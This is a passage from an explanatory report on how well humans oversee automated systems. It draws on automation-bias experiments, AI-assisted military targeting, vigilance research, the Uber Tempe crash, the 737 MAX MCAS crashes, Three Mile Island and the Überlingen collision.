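Even a person with enough time may approve a bad request because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself. This bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't mention it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students performed simple flying tasks on a computer, such as keeping a symbol on a moving target and responding when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges were always right.

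Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the correct reading was on their screens.

They followed the aid even though they thought it was sometimes wrong. On average, they estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%. A warning that a system can be wrong may therefore do little to make people check it.

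The aided students still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the others. If all errors are equally harmful, they were better off with the aid. The case for removing it depends on the aid's own errors being much more harmful than ordinary human errors, which is plausible for a weapon.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

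In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested computer recommendations for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Sixty-four engineering students chose which missile to send to a newly discovered target, using a printed table of the missiles, their current targets and the time left to redirect each one. Each student did this once with the computer's ranking of the options and once without. The experimenters gave half of the students intelligence that the computer couldn't take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

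The students decided faster with the recommendations, but not more accurately overall. They made significantly more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. The study compared decisions made with and without recommendations, so it doesn't show whether people catch more errors when approving or when vetoing.

Automation bias doesn't fall steadily as people learn more about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an online experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. A short course on AI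 could therefore make an approver more likely to rely too much on its advice.

Military training may make people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier study. The comparison covered the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer in the 7 or 10 seconds they had. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

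Being told that the adviser had been extensively tested also nearly doubled how often the cadets changed their answers, while the public responded almost the same way to tested and untested advisers.

It is less clear that training caused the difference. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, and a person who is sure of the answer has less reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they don't claim to have identified the cause. Each participant judged only ten aircraft, so nobody faced a long queue.

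Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably too high. The analysis includes almost exactly as many trials as there were easy trials with AI advice, so it seems to count people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had nothing to change. Still, people do sometimes reject correct information from a machine, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did with their computer's altitude readings.

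### Approving targets at speed

The most serious allegation of hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published a report by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The report said that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, before authorising a strike. It also said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10% of cases.

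If those figures are right, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A 20-second check that the target was male would have caught any women listed by mistake, but almost none of the other errors. But the figures come from anonymous testimony, which outsiders can't verify.

The Israeli military rejected the report. According to The Cove, the military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said that such systems help human analysts and don't replace them, and called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact". The Cove argues that even on the military's account, its human review procedure isn't documented well enough for an independent reviewer to check.

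Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. In a footnote citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. More time or more reviewers might have helped if officers were rushing, but if commanders had decided to accept doubtful targets, even a careful officer following the rules would have approved them.

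The evidence on American targeting is more about the number of strikes than the quality of the checks. The US military's Maven Smart System combines sensor data and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, a 20-person team from the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, according to press reports they cite, the system got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

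Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports a claim by US Central Command that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but approvers could have spent longer on each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour per target. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets long before the war, as militaries usually do for the opening day of a campaign. Estimating the checking time would require knowing how many people approved targets, how many targets were new that day and how many the approvers rejected.

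If a team approves every machine recommendation, the recommendations may be excellent or the team may have stopped checking them. The approval rate alone doesn't show which, but a commander could find out by adding known errors to the queue during an exercise and counting how many the team rejects.

### The officer who doubted a missile warning

People can resist a machine's conclusion even when the stakes are very high. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre that used satellites to watch for an American nuclear attack. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, and the usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the warning.

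Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubt. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, had detected nothing, though any missiles would not yet have been in their view. He also admitted he had been far from certain.

Petrov had advantages that a person approving a long list of targets lacks. He had a single alarm to judge and several minutes to think about it. He also had a clear idea, independent of the computer, of what a real attack would look like. An officer who sees the three-hundredth name on a list may know nothing about that person except what the system displays.

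The Petrov case is strong evidence that a person can be a useful check, but poor evidence of how often people are, since it is famous for how unusual and important his judgement was. He was also not the last safeguard, because he reported to his superiors and Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate.

### What helps approvers catch mistakes

Adding a second reviewer may not catch more bad requests. Skitka and her colleagues tested two-person crews on their flying tasks and reported in 2000 that pairs were as likely as people working alone to follow an automated aid's wrong instructions and to miss events it didn't announce. Both members of a pair saw the same aid, so their errors were not independent. If they had been, like those of well-separated reactor sensors, the two would rarely have made the same mistake. Prompting people to verify the aid's instructions didn't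 help either. Training them specifically about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed.

The Cove proposes requiring a second approver for AI-recommended strikes above a certain level of risk to civilians, with a limit on how much delay this may add. Nobody has tested this rule. It would probably work better if the second approver used different evidence from the first. Limiting it to the riskiest strikes makes sense because a second 90-second check of all 30 requests an hour would double the work from 45 minutes to 90.

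Holding people responsible has mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some pilots in a flight simulation study that they would be accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. It is much easier for an organisation to write a rule making approvers answerable for mistakes than to make them feel answerable.

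A more promising approach is to let people form a judgement before they see the machine's. Cummings and Guerlain chose a version of this for the Tomahawk prototype after their experiment. The computer would spare the operator a tedious search by listing every missile that could reach the target, but it wouldn't rank them. The drawback is speed, since the students had decided faster with the ranking. In the aircraft-identification experiments, participants also had to answer before they received advice, and they followed wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students. But the tasks were too different to attribute this to the order of steps, and neither study tested the same task both ways.

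The evidence for a cap on the rate of requests is indirect but fairly strong. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, each volunteer flew one session with seven events that required a new plan and another with 13. Waiting time was significantly longer in the busier session, both for drones in a queue and for drones whose problems the operator hadn't noticed. The researchers didn't test a cap, however. A cap also has a drawback, because if the analyst may receive only 28 requests an hour and the machine produces 50, someone has to decide what happens to the other 22.

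## Watching a machine that rarely fails

An approver has to respond to every action, even if only by pressing a button, while a supervisor with a veto may have nothing to do for weeks and then have a few seconds to stop a mistake. Psychologists have found three reasons why the supervisor may fail to act: attention fades over a long watch, people check a machine less once they are used to it working, and people who only watch lose track of what is going on.

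### Why people stop noticing

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked for research on radar operators who missed faint signals on their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Servicemen watched it for two hours and responded to each double jump they saw. Their detection rate fell by about 10% within the first half hour, then declined more slowly. Shorter sessions, breaks and feedback all helped, as did amphetamines for a while.

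The servicemen still caught most of the double jumps, but their conditions were easier than those of someone supervising a reliable machine. They had no other work, and a double jump came every few minutes, while a supervisor may wait months for a failure. Psychologists still disagree about why attention fades. If the cause is boredom, giving the watcher more to do should help, but if sustained attention is itself exhausting, extra work would make the problem worse.

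Complacency, which means monitoring a machine less because it has usually been right, can affect people who are busy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 volunteers a flight simulation in which they tracked a target, managed fuel and watched engine gauges. Automation handled the gauges but sometimes missed a malfunction, which the volunteer then had to catch. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied during the session for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability caught roughly a third of the automation's failures, compared with about four-fifths in the other group.

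When watching the gauges was their only job, volunteers detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This suggests that complacency is partly a choice about where to look. A person with three jobs, one of them automated, attends to the other two, which is sensible as long as the automation works. An employer who fills a supervisor's quiet hours with other work may therefore be causing the problem. A research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it.

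Even someone who keeps looking may not understand what they see. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in students using an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, to choose routes for a simulated car. The students' control ranged from making every decision to making none. The expert system then failed, and the students had to decide by themselves.

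Students who had used full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mostly to the change from actively working things out to passively receiving information. The students' reported workload didn't differ between the levels.

### The operator who is out of practice

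Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why these problems can get worse as machines improve. Engineers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. He takes over when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual. He also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

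The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer gets no such preparation and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge's argument about monitoring applies directly to a veto. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the computer has the job because human judgement isn't good enough, the supervisor has no sound basis for judging them either, and is left with what she calls an "impossible task".

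That conclusion is too strong for some machines. A driver doesn't need to repeat a car's calculations to see that it is heading for a pedestrian. The conclusion better fits a system that ranks hundreds of possible missile tracks, because the supervisor may have no independent way to recognise a bad ranking. Bainbridge also cites Mackworth's work as showing that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. However, Mackworth's servicemen still noticed some of what they were watching for, even though their performance declined.

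Much of the paper is reasoning rather than measurement, though Bainbridge draws on experiments and on plants she knew. At one plant, the operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. She also worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

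### Does more automation make failures worse?

Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested this idea in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They called the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, since a taller tree falls further. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated the correlation between that order and the order of the results. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell every time.

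| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine performance and worsened performance after the automation failed. The evidence that automation reduces people's workload is weak, since six experiments found that it did, four found no relation and two found that it increased workload.

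The effect was much larger when automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose what to do. For that change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Six experiments covered the change, but the figure seems to come from only two of them, because the others didn't measure what happened when people had to go back to manual control.

Approval and veto are both past that boundary, since in both the computer has already chosen an action. The pooled analysis therefore gives a reason to prefer a display that explains the situation over a machine that proposes a response, but it provides little evidence on whether the machine should then wait for a person's approval. It also doesn't show how much harm extra automation does. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and her colleagues used only the rank order of the conditions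 and whether the differences were statistically significant.

Most of the volunteers were students. The trade-off looked no different in the experiments that used experts in realistic simulations, but there were only three of these. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the pooled experiments can predict much about complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably, so designers should learn from studying work in those settings instead of relying on deductions from a general model. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off model, which he helped to develop, and argues that modified versions can answer some of its critics. It seems plausible that the effect runs in the same direction for a reactor or a missile battery, but these experiments are not a sound basis for estimating its size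 there.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental software, which drove a mapped route by itself while an employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

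| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
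| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | The hold ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The driver's steering switches the system off | Begins to steer |

The sensors worked, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. A person watching something move steadily across the road can tell that it is crossing without knowing what it is, but the software kept starting over as if the object were new. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

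Uber had added the one-second hold because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The hold applied whenever avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very abrupt increase in braking. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car didn't alert the driver when the hold began. When it ended, the software braked hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

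Removing the hold alone might not have helped much. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph (56 km/h), because the limits made the braking build up slowly. Braking as hard as the car and road allowed could have stopped the car just short of her, if the brakes had taken full effect at once.

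The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the test software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

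This left the driver as the main protection. The woman was in clear view from at least 5.6 seconds before impact, and a car at that speed could stop if hard braking began about 1.1 seconds before impact. A driver watching the road therefore had about 4.5 seconds to start braking, longer than the average takeover in the simulator studies. By the time the alert came, it was too late to stop the car.

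Her phone was streaming a television show at the bottom of the centre console, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down there. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She had driven the route 73 times since her training. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

Uber had forbidden its drivers to watch television at the wheel, so this could be seen as simple misconduct, but the company did little to enforce the ban. Its managers rarely looked at recordings from the driver-facing cameras unless someone had reported a problem. They still identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Since they checked so little, the habit was probably more common. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos, so nobody knows whether she had been attentive at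 first and grown complacent.

Until the autumn of 2017, a second Uber employee sat in the passenger seat of each test car and recorded unusual events. Uber then gave that task to the driver, who used a simpler tablet. Having one person per car allowed Uber to run more test cars, but the NTSB found that the change increased the driver's workload and removed a safeguard. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager at the time.

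The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

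When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car and monitored their attention in real time. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second hold and limited the cars to 25 mph. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking at that speed. This makes the original reason for the hold look weaker, but it doesn't show what would happen at 45 mph.

### Watching the driver

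Ordinary cars with partial automation have the same weakness, because they steer and control speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching. In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot. The agency concluded that the system's checks on whether drivers were engaged were too weak for the wide range of conditions in which they could use it. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to have played a part, and opened another inquiry into whether Tesla's software fix was adequate.

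Crash investigations don't count the drivers who took over in time, so they can't show how common inattention is. The meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier experimental findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, but others did not.

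Many cars check only that the driver's hands are on the wheel, which reveals little about whether the driver is paying attention. A camera that follows the driver's eyes is better. In the last three minutes before the crash, the Uber driver looked away from the road seven times for at least three seconds. A monitor with a three-second limit would have sounded each time, the last about three seconds before impact. The last warning alone might have come too late, but the earlier ones could have made her put the phone away or led a supervisor to end the drive.

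Eye tracking also makes mistakes. The driver's work tablet was just above the place where a phone could rest, so an eye tracker could easily confuse the two and warn her about legitimate work. Eye tracking can't measure understanding either. The students in Endsley and Kiris's study could have kept their eyes on the screen and still lost track of the situation.

### Keeping a supervisor ready

Mackworth's results imply that supervisors should rotate, but rotation conflicts with Bainbridge's point that people need time to build a picture of the situation. Suppose a supervisor watches well for 30 minutes and needs 15 minutes beforehand to learn what is happening. Each half-hour watch then takes 45 minutes of someone's time, before any rest, so continuous cover needs at least 50% more people. Without the 15-minute overlap, each change of watch would put a fresh but poorly informed person in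 charge.

Managers can also insert test events. Airport X-ray machines add images of fictional weapons to real bags, which gives screeners more to find and shows who is missing things. This works because the false image tests the screener without making the machine seem unreliable. Bainbridge warns against adding artificial failures to the automation, since operators would stop trusting it. She cites an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A fake failure can also be dangerous in a moving car or a live missile battery. Asking supervisors to keep a written log is safer but may achieve little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

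Manual practice addresses lost skill more directly. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator training if that is impractical. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss a related idea, adaptive automation, which changes the division of work while the system runs. Hand control and adaptive automation both give up some of the automation's benefit during the manual periods. Simulators avoid that loss, but an instructor can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies for solving unfamiliar problems.

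An alarm that shows the machine's confidence could alert a supervisor to look more closely. In Tempe, the software's changing classifications were a sign of uncertainty, but the driver was never shown them. An alert at the first change, 5.2 seconds before impact, would have left her about four seconds to start braking. But the software may have reclassified many harmless objects on every trip, and a driver who hears constant alarms learns to ignore them. Onnasch and her colleagues looked for evidence that clearer displays reduced the harm from automation failures and found none, though they had too few experiments to rule out a benefit.

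Some supervisors do intervene well. In Wang and Zhou's recordings of ordinary driving, drivers who braked or steered usually began before the assistance switched off. They had to watch the road throughout and could see the danger for themselves. But the recordings can't show how often drivers should have taken over and didn't.

People also seem to monitor better when they keep part of the task. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot kept the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. This is some evidence for requiring approval, although the study compared it with full automation and not with a veto.

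About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert warned the Uber driver that the software was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later.

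## Overriding the machine, and when the override is the error

The Uber test car in Tempe gave up control as soon as its driver turned the wheel. Few large machines are that easy to override, and an easy override can do harm if the operator has misread the situation.

### What an override needs

To stop a mistaken shot by the imaginary air-defence battery in its second mode, the operator needs a warning that it is about to fire (the countdown), a "cancel" button within reach, and the authority to press it without first asking headquarters. Her veto has to last, since it achieves little if the computer starts a new countdown against the same aircraft five seconds later. The battery also needs a fallback state, such as holding its fire while she checks the track. The veto always carries some risk, because holding fire is safe if the object is an airliner but dangerous if it is a missile.

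NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) quotes American rules for large airliners that require alerts to let the crew identify an abnormal condition and work out what to do, even when several alerts sound together. The rules also require that, if an automatic control fails, pilots can initially counter it without exceptional skill or strength, by switching it off or by moving the controls in the normal way.

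"Overriding" can mean stopping an action, switching off a function or undoing an effect, and each may need a separate control. The operator can cancel a single shot, but the battery can still fire at the next track. She can switch the battery to approval mode, which stops all automatic shots, including the necessary ones. If an interceptor is already in flight, she needs a way to destroy it. The difference between these kinds of override mattered in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

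### Software that repeated its command

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the wing was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, and it used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time.

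| What the pilots wanted to do | Control | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop one nose-down command | Thumb switches on the control wheel | MCAS could issue another command 5 seconds later |
| Switch MCAS off | Cutout switches between the seats | They also disabled the thumb switches |
| Undo a movement that had already happened | Thumb switches or a hand-turned wheel | The thumb switches needed the motor that MCAS used, and the wheel was hard to turn at high speed |

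On the previous generation of 737, one of the two cutout switches disconnected only the automatic commands and left the thumb switches working.

In October 2018, one of the angle sensors on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high. The false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain eventually used the cutout switches to turn off the motor MCAS was using, then turned it back on, and the problem returned almost immediately. He turned the motor off again, and the crew used the hand-turned wheel for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

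On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, a different crew had the same fault and didn't use the cutout switches. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it with the thumb switches but didn't fully reverse the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

The second crash came on 10 March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines flight left Addis Ababa. The left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The captain only partly reversed the function's first nose-down movement. He reversed the second, but by the time the crew turned the function off with the cutout switches, the nose was still so heavy that he was pulling on the column with a force of about 80 pounds (36 kg).

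The flight recorder shows two brief thumb-switch inputs about 32 seconds before impact. They moved the stabilizer, so someone had probably reconnected its motor. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died in the crash.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and deal with it at once. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed federal guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer without simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots didn't face the stick shaker and other warnings that distracted the airline crews. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

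Indonesia's final report on Lion Air Flight 610 lists nine contributing factors (Cranfield University, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). They include wrong assumptions about pilots, reliance on one sensor and the lack of guidance on MCAS in flight manuals (GlobalSpec, *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*). The Ethiopian report on the 2019 crash near Bishoftu gives MCAS's repeated commands as the probable cause (AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*).

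French and American investigators agreed with the Ethiopian report about MCAS but thought it said too little about the crew. In comments published with *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the French agency BEA points out that the pilots left the engines at take-off thrust. The aircraft exceeded its maximum speed, which made the column and the hand-turned trim wheel unmanageable. In comments quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB says the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures.

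The procedures for handling an MCAS fault were a weak safeguard, since only one of the three crews that faced it landed. The NTSB says Boeing sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash, but Aviation Week reports that regulators ordered instructions for pilots, not formal training. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, acts only once per event and can't push the nose down harder than pilots can counter with the column.

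### Cooling that the operators turned down

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators overrode a safety system that was working correctly. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. The valve stuck open, and coolant escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed.

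The emergency cooling system started automatically and pumped in water at 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. They had learned to stop it from filling completely, since a full pressurizer can't cushion changes in pressure. But the reactor was losing water. Steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water up into the pressurizer, so a high level there didn't mean the core was covered.

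Every hour at the lower rate kept at least 54,000 gallons of water out of the reactor. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that leaving the pumps alone would have prevented the damage even with the valve stuck open.

The operators at Three Mile Island could reach the control, had the authority to use it, and changed the course of the accident when they did, but they misunderstood the plant's condition. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind. The Kemeny Commission found that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it also blamed equipment failures, poor training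 and inadequate procedures.

Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had made the same mistake in September 1977. After a relief valve stuck open, they interfered with the emergency cooling as the pressurizer level rose. The reactor was at only 9% power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the consequences weren't serious. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could have damaged the fuel. Neither the company nor the regulator passed the lesson on to other plants.

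At Three Mile Island, a second operator with the same training might well have agreed to cut the flow of emergency cooling water. But a supervisor who had just arrived correctly suspected that the relief valve was open and had the backup valve closed.

In April 1979 the NRC told similar plants to stop operators from overriding automatic safety actions. If low pressure triggered emergency cooling, operators had to leave it on for at least 20 minutes and until the coolant was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point, unless the plant's low-pressure pumps had taken over. Operators could still turn the system down, but only after checking how far the coolant was below boiling.

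### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed too late. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes the sequence of events.

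| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins an order to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS orders a descent |
| 34 | | The pilot switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 33 | The copilot mentions the order to climb; the pilot in command says the controller is guiding them down | |
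| 29 | The controller repeats his order | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports the descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb; the aircraft keeps descending | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

The BFU named the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against TCAS as the two immediate causes. It also blamed incomplete and contradictory rules on the use of TCAS, and managers who for years had let one controller work alone at night while a colleague rested. The controller was covering two workstations and had lost his main telephone line during maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him by phone.

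The Tupolev crew had reason to obey the controller. His order came first, he seemed to know about the other aircraft, and he repeated his instruction. Their airline's manual called air traffic control the basic means of avoiding collisions, although it also forbade manoeuvres against a TCAS order. International guidance left pilots free to use their best judgement.

According to the BFU, the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. TCAS would normally have separated the aircraft if both crews had obeyed it. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. TCAS can reverse its orders when a crew goes the wrong way, but only if the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, among other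 conditions. Because these two were descending together, they never met the conditions.

The BFU argued that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS does, and that checking with the controller could use up the time needed to escape. It therefore recommended the rule now in force, which gives TCAS orders priority over a controller's. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes an earlier warning, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people aboard nearly collided in almost the same circumstances in January 2001.

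Clearer rules haven't eliminated the problem. The Swiss investigators' *Final Report no. 2165* (SAIB) concerns a near-collision in June 2011 between a Germanwings Airbus and a business jet. According to a summary of the findings reproduced in a forum post by Squawk7777 (2013), one crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions, and the aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other.

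### Limits a pilot can or can't exceed

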